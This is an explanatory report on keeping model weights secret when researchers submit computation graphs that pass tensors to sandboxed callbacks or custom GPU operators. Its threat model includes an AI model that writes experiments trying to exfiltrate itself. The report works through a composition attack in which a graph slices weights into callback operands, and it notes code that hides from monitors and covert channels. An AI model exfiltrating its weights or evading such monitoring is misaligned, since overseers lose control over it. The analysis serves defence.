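# Model weight leakage through tensors passed to sandboxed callbacks and custom operators

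## Computation graphs, host callbacks and custom operators

Machine learning frameworks such as JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow let a programmer write a calculation in Python and have a compiler turn it into a program for a graphics processor or similar chip. The result is a computation graph, a network of operations on arrays of numbers that is complete before it runs. Because the graph does not need the Python code that produced it, an organisation with a valuable model can run the graph on a machine that holds the model and keep the Python code elsewhere.

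Frameworks also let a graph pass arrays to code outside it. A host callback sends arrays from the running graph to ordinary code on the host's CPU, while a custom operator passes them to a routine supplied by the user. Whoever writes the graph chooses which arrays to pass, and these can include the model's weights. The security problem is whether a defender can allow callbacks and custom operators at all while keeping the model secret.

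### Weights, activations and tensors

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, treats them as the most important part of an AI system to protect, because they condense the data, algorithms and computing power that went into making it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights does not have to train the model. Running it takes only some computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

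Frameworks store both weights and a model's intermediate results in tensors, which are arrays with a fixed shape and number type. A simple layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to give h = Wx. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while h holds 4,096 numbers. The vector h is an activation, a tensor computed from an input and the weights. Researchers who study how models work spend much of their time on activations. The framework represents both W and h as tensors and has no label marking W as secret.

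### From a Python function to a running graph

JAX is a Python library for numerical computing developed at Google. JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* follows the function f(x, y) = 2x + y through four stages, with x = 3 and y = 4. In this example, x can represent the only weight of a very small model, and y the model's input.

In the first stage, tracing, JAX calls the Python function with stand-ins called tracers instead of the real arrays, and records each operation the function applies to them. A basic tracer has a shape and a number type but no values. JAX's *Key concepts* gives the example of a function that prints its argument. When JAX traces it with the integers 0 to 4 as input, the function prints only a description of a five-element integer array. For f, JAX records two operations, a multiplication by 2 and an addition.

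JAX then "lowers" the recording by rewriting it in StableHLO, the input language of the XLA compiler. The text is still readable and lists two integer parameters, the constant 2, a multiplication and an addition. In the third stage, XLA compiles this into an executable for a particular kind of chip, and in the fourth, the runtime executes it on the actual numbers and returns 10. Later calls with inputs of the same shape and type use the compiled version, and according to JAX's documentation, the Python code does not run again.

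Only the fourth stage, execution, needs the weight. For the other three, the programmer can pass JAX a placeholder that has only a shape and a number type, so a researcher could build the graph for a large model on a laptop that has never held its weights. The exception is an argument that the programmer marks as static, which needs a real value during tracing because JAX builds that value into the graph. With x static and equal to 7, the lowered program has a single parameter and the constant 14, and it returns 19 when y is 5. Anyone who reads that program and knows the function can work out x. The graph and the weights therefore stay separate only if the weights enter at execution as ordinary arguments, and never earlier as constants.

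JAX does not impose this separation by default either. All four stages normally run in one process on one machine. According to JAX's documentation, traced and lowered objects are not safe to save and load in another process, though JAX has separate export functions for that purpose. A defender has to build the separation deliberately. Research code traces and exports the graph. A trusted runtime, the software that holds the unencrypted weights, then loads the graph, compiles it, supplies the weights and executes it.

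### Why submit graphs instead of running code beside the weights

Without a sandbox, researchers' Python usually runs in the same process as the model, where it can read any array and write it to a file or a network connection. It also brings in a lot of third-party software, which attackers can compromise. RAND's catalogue of attacks on AI developers includes the December 2022 compromise of a package that PyTorch depended on.

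RAND recommends that any code with access to the weights present a small attack surface, offer only simple forms of access and include as little outside code as possible. It also notes that most uses of weights do not require free read access to all of them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have such access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argued that a more constrained interface to the weights eases this conflict. Graph submission is one such interface, and it could let hundreds of researchers run experiments on a model without any of them, or their code, holding a copy.

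The demand is strongest at Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of RAND's five levels. A system at SL5 could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, meaning the few operations to which such a state gives its best people and tools. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. For models in active use, it recommended developing something like a hardware security module with an interface designed for machine learning. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that keeps cryptographic keys inside and performs operations with them on request. A runtime that accepts graphs and keeps the weights inside is similar, with the major difference that it runs programs designed by the researcher instead of a short list of fixed operations.

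*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, adopts RAND's term and describes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, budgets of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. It extends SL5 beyond weight theft to cover sabotage and the protection of research, software, and model inputs and outputs. The draft isolates systems that need direct access to the weights in "weight enclaves", where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run and interactive coding is forbidden. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves go in confined environments outside the enclaves.

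These rules would badly slow research into a model's internals, which the draft places inside the enclave because it needs the weights. Such research tends to involve small code changes many times a day, and each change would need review. Graph submission is attractive because a new experiment would be input to software that reviewers had already approved. A graph made only of built-in mathematical operations cannot open a file or a network connection. However, a strict reading of the draft might not allow graph submission, because the draft also requires that only signed code run on the enclave's accelerators, and compiling a new graph produces new accelerator code.

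### Host callbacks

A computation graph that contains only mathematical operations is inconvenient to work with. JAX's *External callbacks* starts with the simplest example, printing an intermediate value. An ordinary Python print statement inside a compiled function runs during tracing, so it shows only a tracer instead of the value. A callback can send the value to the host while the graph is running. In JAX's example, the function computes y = x + 1 for x = 2, and the callback sends y to the host, which prints 3.

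Callbacks also have more substantial uses, such as giving a computation data from the host's disk or network, or access to a library that exists only on the host. The documentation of JAX's older callback interface, JAX (2020), gives the example of finding the eigenvalues of a general matrix. JAX could not compute these on Google's TPU chips, but a callback could compute them on the host with NumPy, the standard Python array library. JAX deprecated that interface in March 2024 and now has three callbacks in its place, which differ mostly in what the compiler may assume about them.

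`jax.pure_callback` is for functions that have no side effects and whose result depends only on their arguments, such as a special function from a scientific library. The function receives its arguments as arrays in the host's memory and must return arrays whose shape and number type the programmer declared in advance. Because the compiler assumes that the function has no side effects, it may repeat or reorder calls to it, or omit a call whose result is unused. The JAX documentation includes an example of omission in which two functions each call a callback that prints a line. The line appears for the function that returns the callback's result, but the compiler deletes the call from the one that ignores it. Repeated calls are common when a program maps a function over a batch of inputs. A setting described in the `jax.pure_callback` reference page determines whether the callback runs once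 for every element or once for the whole batch.

JAX does not check that a function passed to `pure_callback` is pure. It relies on the programmer to ensure this, so a defender should give the label "pure" no weight. The callback can save every array it receives if its environment permits this.

`jax.experimental.io_callback` is for functions that have side effects, such as writing a log or updating a counter. It receives arrays and can return arrays or nothing. The compiler must keep the call even if the program never uses the result. In JAX's example, the callback draws random numbers from a generator on the host. When the program maps it over five elements, the callback runs five times, possibly in a different order on each run. The programmer can require a fixed order, but then cannot map the callback over a batch.

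`jax.debug.callback` receives values and returns nothing to the graph, so it cannot alter any result and has the most limited effect on the computation of the three callbacks. This limit does not keep the tensors secret, because they are still passed out of the graph. JAX does not guarantee that the callback will run, but it works under every transformation JAX offers, including automatic differentiation, which the other two do not support without extra work.

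Because calls can be dropped or repeated, the number of callbacks in the source code does not determine how many times data leaves the graph. A defender who wants that number has to count while the graph runs.

Each call normally copies its inputs from the accelerator to the host and its results back, and according to the JAX documentation, the copying and waiting can slow a program considerably. When the whole program runs on a single CPU, JAX generally skips the copy, and the callback accesses the data where it is already stored. Large models spread each tensor over many accelerators. For programs partitioned this way, the runtime under the older interface collected all the pieces on one device and sent the complete tensor to the host in a single callback, so splitting a weight matrix across chips did not prevent the callback from receiving all of it.

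In standard JAX, the callback runs in the host process that launched the graph. The common proposal for protecting weights is to run it in a separate process inside a sandbox, which limits the memory, files and networks a program can reach, so that the callback can access only the tensors it receives. Those tensors cross the callback boundary when they pass from the trusted runtime to the callback process.

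### Custom calls and custom operators

Callbacks pass tensors to Python, while a custom operator is usually compiled code written in C++ or CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The XLA compiler reaches a custom operator through an instruction called a custom call. OpenXLA's guide, *XLA Custom Calls*, explains that when XLA compiles the graph, the call consists of a target name, some settings, and the shapes and number types of its inputs and outputs. When the graph runs, XLA passes control to a handler, the function registered under that name. The graph contains the target name but not the handler's code, so whoever controls registration in the runtime decides which custom operators a graph can use.

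JAX's *Foreign function interface (FFI)* works through an example, root-mean-square normalisation, which rescales an array x of N numbers:

yₙ = xₙ / √((1/N) Σ xₙ² + ε)

Here the sum runs over the whole array and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The programmer writes the formula in C++, adds a thin wrapper that declares one input array, one output array and the constant, and compiles both into a shared library. A Python program loads the library and registers the handler with JAX, giving a name, a pointer to the function and the type of chip. From then on, any graph in that process can call `rms_norm` by name. JAX treats the call as a black box, so it cannot differentiate the operator, or map it over a batch in the operator's own way, unless the programmer supplies the rules. The `has_side_effect` flag makes the call run even when nothing uses its output, much like a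 call to `io_callback`.

For each tensor, the handler receives a number type, a list of dimensions and a pointer to the data in memory. XLA allocates memory for the results in advance, and the handler writes into it. The handler can reject tensors with the wrong type or dimensions. OpenXLA gives a sample check called `MatchActivations`, which accepts any four-dimensional array of 32-bit floating-point numbers whose first dimension is 1 and whose last is 128. Despite its name, the check doesn't keep out weights, because it examines only type and dimensions and accepts any block of weights that matches them.

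Pointers also make a custom operator more dangerous than a callback that runs in a separate process. C++ does not confine a function to the arrays it receives, so a hostile handler inside the trusted runtime could read anything else that process can read, including the weights. A defender who loads researchers' compiled operators into the runtime loses most of the protection that graph submission was meant to provide.

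Some custom operators do their arithmetic on the host and others on the accelerator. OpenXLA implements one small calculation both ways, adding a repeating array of 128 numbers to an array of 2,048. In the host version, the handler loops over the numbers in the host's memory. In the GPU version, the handler still runs on the host, but it receives pointers to the accelerator's memory and queues a kernel, a routine that runs on the accelerator. The tensors can stay in the accelerator's memory throughout. An accelerator operator therefore involves two pieces of outside code, the handler on the host and the kernel on the accelerator. A sandbox around a host process does not enclose the kernel, which runs on the chip that holds the weights.

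People usually want such kernels for speed. FlashInfer, a library of hand-tuned CUDA kernels for running language models, ships each kernel as a shared library that JAX programs run through custom calls. Its kernels target the stage when a model generates text one token at a time, which is limited by how fast the chip can read memory. The JAX documentation recommends the foreign function interface only as a last resort, since XLA or Pallas, JAX's own language for writing kernels, typically gives good performance with less effort.

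The other large frameworks have close equivalents. In PyTorch, `torch.library.custom_op` turns a Python function into an operator that the compiler leaves intact. *JAX & Pallas*, a guide on a personal website, names it, together with the kernel language Triton, as the counterpart of Pallas. TensorFlow has `tf.py_function` and `tf.numpy_function` for calling Python from a graph, and `tf.load_op_library` for loading compiled operators. In all of these frameworks, whoever writes the graph can choose which tensors it passes to code that the framework did not supply.

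### The threat model

The adversary writes both the graph and the callback. The adversary could be a dishonest researcher, an intruder with a researcher's account, or an AI model that writes experiments. Thiergart and colleagues class models that try to exfiltrate themselves as a form of insider threat. The adversary probably already knows the architecture, which RAND considers much harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many employees need to know it.

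The trusted runtime compiles the graph it receives, executes it correctly, and sends the callback only the tensors that the graph specifies. The graph takes the weights as arguments at execution, so the adversary does not have them at the start.

The adversary wants a usable copy of the weights outside the defender's control. If the weights reach the callback process, they must still leave it for somewhere the adversary can collect them. Where research code receives a graph's ordinary outputs, the weights can also leak through those outputs, and a defender who monitors only the callbacks would miss the leak.

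Assuming an honest runtime is generous, because compilers have bugs. RAND also lists flaws in machine learning software and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or electromagnetic emissions, among the routes to stolen weights, and an SL5 adversary would try them all. But the assumption isolates a problem that better software engineering would not remove, since every component works as its makers intended and the graph performs only operations that the runtime allows. Thiergart and colleagues call it a composition attack when individually authorised operations are combined to carry data out, and they report that the security features of current AI accelerators lack mechanisms to prevent such attacks.

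## The case for running callback code in a separate process

Running a callback or custom operator inside the trusted runtime's own process is the easiest option but the least secure, because code there can read weights that the graph never passed to it. An operating system gives each process a private address space, which maps the addresses its code uses to the computer's physical memory, and all the code in a process shares that map. Writing the callback in Python instead of C++ does not prevent such reads, since Python's standard library can read any address in the process.

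A separate process has its own address space, which does not map the runtime's memory. A pointer to the weights is useless there because the same address either refers to the process's own data or is unmapped.

The argument for a separate process is strong because it does not depend on what the callback code does. Nobody can predict how arbitrary code will behave in a process that holds secrets, but if the code runs in its own process, a defender can ignore most of its behaviour and concentrate on the data that passes between the two processes. Researchers can also keep revising their callbacks and importing large packages without waiting for a review.

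### How tensors cross the boundary

A call to a callback in its own process goes as follows:

1. The graph reaches the callback, and the runtime copies the tensors that the call names from the accelerator to a buffer in the host's memory.
2. The runtime sends the callback process a message with the number type, dimensions and contents of each tensor. The message contains no pointers into the runtime's memory.
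3. The callback process rebuilds the arrays, runs the researcher's function and sends the results back in the same format.
4. The runtime compares the type and dimensions of each result with those the graph declared, and rejects a mismatch.
5. The runtime copies the results to the accelerator, and the graph continues.

Results returned from the callback process need as much care as the data sent to it, because a hostile callback could try to attack the runtime through them. Pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects, can run code when a program loads it. If the runtime loaded pickled results, the callback process could take over the runtime and read the weights. Plain arrays of numbers are much safer because the runtime has little to interpret.

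Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* similarly require a sandbox for any model that processes complex data from untrusted sources. They recommend passing inputs as safe types, checking their size and format, limiting the size of outputs and disabling custom operators that might parse complex formats. The guidelines warn that an attacker who controls any input to a model may control all of its output. These rules protect Chrome's users from hostile websites. They are not designed to keep weights secret, which Chromium considers infeasible on a user's own device.

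Copying takes time, so a designer may prefer shared memory, a region that both processes can access. This preserves the separation if the region contains only the tensors for that call. The runtime should also copy each result out of the region before checking it, because otherwise the callback could change the result after the runtime checks it but before the runtime uses it.

### Which attacks a separate process stops

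The clearest benefit of a separate process is protection against stray memory reads. A numerical library with a bug may read past the end of an array and return whatever lies next to it, which could be part of the weights if the library runs in the runtime's process. In a separate callback process, the library would return only the callback's own data. This separation protects equally well against deliberate reads, unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the operating system or in the runtime's message handling.

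Flaws in Python packages become less serious for the same reason. If an attacker compromises a package that a callback imports, as happened with the PyTorch dependency in RAND's catalogue, the malicious code has only the callback process's access. A crash in the package also need not crash the runtime.

Running callback code in a separate process makes a strict sandbox practical, because operating systems attach most permissions to processes. The runtime has to read weight files and use the accelerator's driver, so it would not work under rules tight enough for untrusted code. A callback that only does arithmetic would, since it needs no network access and very few files. The sandbox is still necessary because a private address space does not by itself prevent a program from opening files or network connections. Stopping the process from passing on data it legitimately receives is harder,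 and a sandbox may not be able to do it.

Separation also makes misbehaviour easier to detect. Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the operating system. Ali and Case (2026) point out in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that a single instruction to load a PyTorch model can trigger thousands of these calls from the framework, the GPU software and other libraries. A list of the calls doesn't show which ones came from the model, so their monitoring tool, ModelShield, has to tag each call with the model operation that triggered it and follow the tags across threads and child processes. A monitor on a separate callback process would have fewer unrelated calls to filter out, since the runtime and the accelerator's driver would make theirs from a different process.

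### Evidence that graphs and operators need containment

Most published research on containing machine learning code concerns attacks on users who download a model file that the attacker wrote. The attacker wants the user's files or control of the user's computer, not the weights. The findings apply in part to weight leakage, because in both settings an untrusted person supplies a graph that someone else's runtime executes.

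TensorFlow's developers describe models as programs in their security policy and consider running an untrusted graph equivalent to running untrusted code. A user who loads an untrusted saved graph should assume that the TensorFlow process effectively executes arbitrary code, and should run that process in a sandbox. The TensorFlow server, which is meant for internal networks only, accepts connections from anywhere and runs the graphs it receives without checking them. The developers make users responsible for isolating tenants from one another and do not treat missing isolation as a vulnerability in TensorFlow.

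The policy is less strict about compilation. Compiling an untrusted model through the recommended XLA and JAX entry points "should be safe", but some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools require caution. A defender who accepts untrusted graphs therefore has reason to keep those tools out of the trusted runtime.

TensorFlow graphs are powerful partly because many of the framework's built-in operations are not mathematical. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) systematically searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for persistent functions, which TensorFlow saves in the model file as part of the graph, and used a language model to classify what each could do. They found 1,083 and used 20 of them to build four attacks, which they called TensorAbuse. The attacks leaked a file, exposed the user's network address, ran arbitrary code and gave the attacker shell access. The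 checks at Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, two sites for sharing models, missed all four, as did the scanner ModelScan.

Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, used an AI agent to extend the search to TensorFlow 2.18.0. The agent worked through the source code file by file, using one tool to find persistent functions and another to judge whether a function could read or write files or use the network. It could also consult TensorFlow's documentation and search the web to distinguish a function's official purpose from its other abilities. The language model sometimes wrote example code that did not work, so Nabeel and Starov recommended that a person check its findings.

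The paper lists seven hand-verified examples without giving a total. Two read files, two write files, two send data over a network and one receives it. Some sound harmless, such as a printing operation that can append to a file and a debugging operation that can send a tensor to another computer. One of the two demonstration attacks also used `tf.py_function`, TensorFlow's host callback, as a step in stealing a file.

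The debugging operation runs inside the runtime, so a graph could use it to send weights over the network without a callback. Moving callback code to a separate process therefore helps only if the runtime also blocks built-in operations that access files or networks. This is easier with XLA graphs, because few of their operations have outside effects and custom calls work only for registered names.

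Sandboxing the whole model, as TensorFlow advises, protects the host from the model but leaves the weights exposed to any untrusted code in the same sandbox. To keep the weights secret, the defender needs a boundary between them and that code.

### What the detectors found

Two research groups have tried to detect malicious models by monitoring the models as they run. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) observes that ordinary models make few requests to the operating system, and that these are predictable in each phase of use, such as loading or inference. Its tool, RE-MOAT, lists the permitted actions for each combination of framework and phase, and reports anything else.

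To write the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checked each new kind of action by hand. The five lists are short, with 4 to 21 entries each and only 27 different entries in total.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 test exploits, including the four TensorAbuse attacks and four exploits of a flaw that was not yet public. The researchers also ran it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, in the loading phase only. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. On a separate set of 334 models, it made no errors by the researchers' own definition of an attack, but it missed 21 models that earlier work had labelled malicious, most of which only printed a message.

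Ali and Case tested ModelShield on a larger collection of 145,000 models and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. ModelShield detected it three days after its upload, when users had already downloaded it 108 times. Four existing scanners, which inspect model files without running them, detected between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models. ModelShield also detected all 29 published variants of attacks designed to evade scanners. Its median analysis time was 12.3 seconds per model.

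These results support containment. Inspecting files in advance misses many attacks, so a defender should not rely on reading and approving research code. The short lists in RE-MOAT also suggest that a sandbox can be strict without breaking ordinary model code, although research callbacks are more varied and may need more access.

Neither tool addresses weight theft through a permitted channel. Digregorio and colleagues note that matrix operations do not generate system calls, so their tool cannot detect the arithmetic inside a graph. A graph that arranged weights into a tensor and passed it to an authorised callback would look normal to this kind of monitor. RE-MOAT also has no defences against code that detects monitoring and hides its malicious behaviour while monitored, which an SL5 adversary could write.

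### Pathways and colocated Python

Google already runs user code in a separate process on its TPU machines. Its Pathways system, which it uses to train models such as Gemini, lets one JAX program control thousands of TPU chips. The program sends its graphs through a proxy server, and worker processes on the TPU machines run the compiled graphs. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Pathways on Cloud* also describes a sidecar server that runs on the same machine as a worker and executes the user's Python code. The sidecar and the worker communicate over gRPC, a common system for calling functions in another process.

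JAX's *Colocated Python* documents an experimental interface to the sidecar. The programmer wraps an ordinary Python function, and JAX sends it to the machines that hold the relevant accelerators. The function takes and returns arrays. The programmer can declare the result shapes in advance or let JAX determine them by running the function once. This arrangement closely resembles the proposed callback process, except that a program calls a colocated function the same way it calls a compiled one, whereas a host callback runs from inside a graph.

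Google's stated reason for colocated Python, which runs beside the accelerators, is that it reduces the delay in moving data between them and the controlling program. Google Cloud's guide for moving JAX programs to Pathways lists data loading and checkpointing as the main uses. Checkpointing saves a model's state, including its weights, so one purpose of colocated Python is to handle the data that a defender would want to withhold from it.

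JAX's documentation includes a colocated function that writes its input to a file without special permission. Google Cloud also offers a configuration in which the sidecar shares host memory with the worker to avoid copying. Google makes no claim about whether this is safe for secrets, which would depend on what else is in the shared region. Pathways is good evidence that user Python can run in a separate server at large scale, but not that the separation protects weights.

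### Kernels on the accelerator

A process boundary on the host gives much less protection against custom operators that run on the accelerator. On an Nvidia GPU, each program normally creates a context, which is the equivalent of a CPU process and has its own address space. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) explains that a kernel cannot reach another context's memory, but that kernels within one context share all of its memory. If the trusted runtime launches a researcher's kernel in the context that holds the weights, the kernel can read them.

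The defender could give the kernel its own context and copy the operands there. By default, the GPU runs one context at a time, and switching between them is slow. Nvidia offers two ways to run programs side by side. Its Multi-Process Service keeps their memory separate, but in tests by Pavlidakis and colleagues, an illegal access by one program also terminated the others. A hostile kernel could therefore disrupt the runtime, though not read its memory. Multi-Instance GPU solves that problem by dividing a high-end chip into isolated hardware partitions. However, changing the partitions requires resetting the whole GPU, and one partition cannot use another's computing power. In either case, the extra copying reduces the speed advantage that is usually the reason for writing a custom kernel.

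Guardian keeps everything in one context and confines kernels with software. A manager process is the only program with access to the GPU. It divides the GPU's memory into partitions, and before a kernel can run, Guardian rewrites its code so that every read and write stays inside the right partition. The rewritten code calculates

safe address = (requested address AND mask) OR base

where base is the start of the partition and the mask keeps only the last digits of the address. A decimal version shows the idea. If a partition runs from 7000 to 7999 and a kernel asks for address 5123, Guardian keeps the 123 and adds it to 7000, so that the kernel reads 7123, in its own partition. The method needs partitions whose size is a power of two. It does not detect the attempt, but the attempt fails.

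The two extra instructions take about 8 clock cycles, compared with 220 to 350 for an ordinary read from the GPU's main memory. Guardian added 4% to 12% to the running time of neural networks in PyTorch and the older framework Caffe, with an average of 9%. A version that checked each address and reported violations took 1.7 times as long as unprotected code. When several programs shared a GPU, Guardian was 4.84% slower than the Multi-Process Service and 37% faster than letting the programs take turns. The researchers used workstation and consumer GPUs and mostly image-recognition networks, so the slowdown for a large language model could differ.

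Guardian isolates applications from each other but does not protect arrays within a single application. To protect weights with it, a defender would have to treat the researcher's kernel as a separate application and put its operands in their own partition. No published test covers this use. Guardian also does not yet protect some kinds of GPU memory, and it does not address side-channel attacks.

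### Checking the bounds of each array

A finer method would confine a kernel to the arrays it received, without partitions. Existing tools do this poorly. Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, wrote 149 small programs, each with one memory error, and ran them on three Nvidia GPUs. Without protection, 134 of the errors had their intended effect, such as revealing a value from another array. Nvidia's memcheck, a widely used debugging tool, detected 18 of the 144 errors to which it applied.

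A GPU may place arrays next to each other. A kernel that runs past the end of one array then accesses another valid array, and a tool that looks only for accesses to unallocated memory does not detect the error. Singh and colleagues also note that kernels can reach pinned memory, a part of the host's memory that the GPU can address. An error there affects host data that a sandbox around the callback process does not control.

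In *GPUArmor*, Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) propose a remedy that records the start and size of every array and checks each access against them, using a small hardware cache to speed up lookups. In simulations of 28 kernels, it slowed programs by 2.3% on average. It also avoids the drawbacks of earlier designs. GPUShield could track only 128 arrays, while some of the kernels had more than a thousand, and cuCatch used an extra 12.5% of memory. However, GPUArmor requires hardware changes, and the test kernels came from fields such as molecular simulation, 5G decoding and graphics.

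Bounds checks of this type are also meant mainly to catch mistakes, and a hostile kernel is harder to stop. GPUArmor finds an array's limits by looking up the pointer that the kernel starts from. If a kernel could construct its own pointer to the weights, the lookup might return the weights' limits and allow the access. Guardian's masking avoids this weakness because it forces every address into the partition, wherever the pointer came from.

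A third approach is to prove that the kernel is safe, which adds no overhead while it runs. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that prove memory and thread safety for existing CUDA kernels under explicit contracts, which state the conditions each proof depends on. A proof covers every input that meets the contract, whereas testing tools find only the errors that occur with the inputs tested. To be useful to a defender, the contract would have to limit the kernel to accessing its operands, and the runtime would have to enforce the contract's conditions at each call. Every new kernel would need its own proof, so the method is better suited to operators reused across many experiments than to code that a researcher rewrites several times a day.

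## The case that a separate process protects little

A separate process stops callback code from reading memory that the runtime did not send it. An adversary who also writes the graph does not need to read that memory, because the graph can copy the weights into the tensors sent to the callback. The callback then receives them through the normal interface, without exploiting a runtime bug or breaking the sandbox's rules.

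### The premises

The objection depends on four premises:

1. The graph can read the weights.
2. The graph's author chooses the callback's operands, meaning the tensors that the callback receives.
3. The sandbox restricts what the callback does, but not what the graph sends it.
4. Data in the callback process can reach the adversary.

If all four premises are true, the adversary can write a graph that copies weights into an operand, and then collect them from the callback process. To prevent this, a defender has to make at least one premise false. The premises imply only that some of the weights can leak. How many depends on how much data crosses the callback boundary.

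Little published research examines this exact arrangement. The frameworks' documentation gives direct evidence about what a graph can read and send, but evidence about sandboxes and the routes out of them comes mostly from systems that protect other secrets, such as training data.

### A toy example

Suppose that one layer of a model computes y = xW for a text of two tokens. The input x has a row of four numbers for each token, and the weight matrix W has four rows and three columns, so the activation y has two rows and three columns:

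```
x = | 1  0  2  1 |    W = |  2  -1   0 |    y = xW = |  1   3   6 |
    | 0  1  1  3 |        |  1   3  -2 |             | -2  10  11 |
                          |  0   1   1 |
                          | -1   2   4 |
```

An honest graph sends y to the callback, perhaps so that a researcher can plot it. The interface declares a 2 × 3 array of 16-bit numbers. A dishonest graph also computes y, but then copies the first two rows of W into a new 2 × 3 array of 16-bit numbers and sends that array instead:

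```
|  2  -1   0 |
|  1   3  -2 |
```

A second call with the other two rows gives the callback all of W. The only extra step is slicing (copying part of an array). Frameworks include it as a basic operation because ordinary models use it all the time.

The runtime checks that each array's number type and dimensions match the declaration. Both arrays pass, and nothing else in the interface distinguishes them. Chromium's guidelines give an array of floating-point numbers as an example of a "safe type" for a model's output, but the guidelines are about memory safety. Such an array is safe in that sense because it is hard to parse incorrectly. The array in the example meets this standard even though it contains half of the layer's weights.

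A defender who compares each operand with the stored weights and blocks exact copies would catch only careless attempts, because a graph can transform the weights before sending them and the adversary can reverse the transformation later. *Your Model Is Leaking* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a related problem, in which activations that an organisation had approved for export matched their declared format but still carried information that the recipients had no permission to see.

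### Can a defender deny the graph access to the weights?

A graph that runs a model has to read the model's weights. In the example, any runtime needs W to compute xW, and once W is an operand of the multiplication, other operations in the same graph can use it too. TensorFlow's developers say there is currently no good way to detect malicious graphs, so a defender cannot expect a scanner to distinguish harmful uses of W from the necessary one.

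This case assumes that researchers write the graph that runs the model, which is not true of Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines. Tinker's users design their own training algorithms for open-weight language models, but they cannot run arbitrary code on the machines that hold the weights. According to *the thinking machines tinker api is good news for ai control*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, working this way would be a large change for AI companies. The post's "informed guess" is that 90% of the researchers at leading developers who fine-tune models do so with scripts that run on machines with access to the weights.

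The post argues that most machine learning research could use an interface like Tinker's. The main exception it names is research on model internals, but that research has some of the strongest reasons to use callbacks. As a compromise, the runtime could run the model itself and give the researcher's graph only certain activations. This would reduce the leak but might not stop it, because ordinary activations can also reveal weights.

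### Who chooses the operands?

The graph's author normally chooses a callback's operands, so this premise does not depend on a mistake by the defender. In JAX, the programmer does not declare what an operand represents, and according to the documentation, JAX cannot look inside the callback.

The defender can make the premise false by taking the choice away. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) proposes an early version of this idea as a defence against malicious code that plants hidden behaviour in a model during training. Because the attack changes the computation graph, the defence checks that the graph at every training step exactly matches a trusted one, such as a signed graph published with the model's code.

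For callbacks, requiring an exact match with an approved graph would stop a researcher from replacing y with a slice of W, but it would also block every new experiment until someone approved a new graph. Even then, if the approved graph contained a slicing operation whose position came from an ordinary input, a researcher could change which numbers reached the callback without changing the graph.

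### What a sandbox can check

The trusted runtime passes the operands to the callback before the callback does anything, and every callback must be able to receive them. Stricter sandbox rules therefore do not help with this part of the problem. A callback with no file or network access would still receive the two rows of W.

A defender could place a filter between the runtime and the sandbox, and a filter that kept weights out would make the third premise false. But a filter cannot reliably recognise weights from a tensor's type, dimensions and contents. It would instead have to limit the amount of data, accept only tensors that the runtime can identify as activations by their origin, or analyse the graph to find out how each operand depends on the weights. An ordinary sandbox does none of these things.

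### Can the data get out?

The most promising premise to attack is that data in the callback process can reach the adversary, because that depends on the rest of the system. *INTCC* (2026), a design for interactive work on confidential data, lists three direct ways for a malicious user's code to send data out: standard output (the text a program prints), changes to files, and the network. A sandbox can close or redirect all three.

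*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) describes a system, CITADEL++, that takes this approach. A model owner supplies code that computes gradients, the adjustments used in training, from other people's confidential data. Nobody may inspect the code, so the system assumes it could be malicious. It limits the code's network connections so that the gradients must pass through a privacy barrier before they go anywhere else. CITADEL++ protects data from the model owner rather than weights from a callback, but a defender could put the same kind of barrier after a callback.

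Two other routes are harder to close. The first is the result that most callbacks return to the graph. The graph can include that result in the ordinary output that the researcher receives, so data may still leave through the runtime even if the process cannot send it out directly. The second is a covert channel, which carries signals through something not intended for communication, such as the timing of messages. *IOValve*, which presents a sandbox design from Microsoft Research, notes that existing sandboxes do not address covert channels, which limits how well they protect confidential data.

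Researchers also need to learn something from their experiments, so a useful system cannot block all output. The defender can realistically aim to limit the output's size and control its form.

### How much one call can reveal

A simple bound limits the leak through each call. A tensor that occupies B bits can take at most 2^B different values. Its recipient can distinguish at most that many possibilities, and so learns at most B bits about the weights. In the notation of information theory,

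I(W; T) ≤ H(T) ≤ B

where T is the content of the tensor, H(T) is the recipient's uncertainty about T before it arrives, and I(W; T) is the amount by which seeing T reduces the recipient's uncertainty about the weights W. Over n calls with tensors of the same size, the total is at most nB bits.

In the toy example, the declared array holds six 16-bit numbers, or 96 bits, and W holds twelve, or 192 bits. If every pattern of bits in W is equally likely, no method can transfer W in a single call. The dishonest graph transfers it in two calls, which is the minimum.

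The bound is useful to a defender because it holds regardless of how the graph computes the tensor or how well the adversary disguises the contents. It is the same for benign and malicious graphs, so it gives the worst case rather than an estimate of what a normal experiment reveals.

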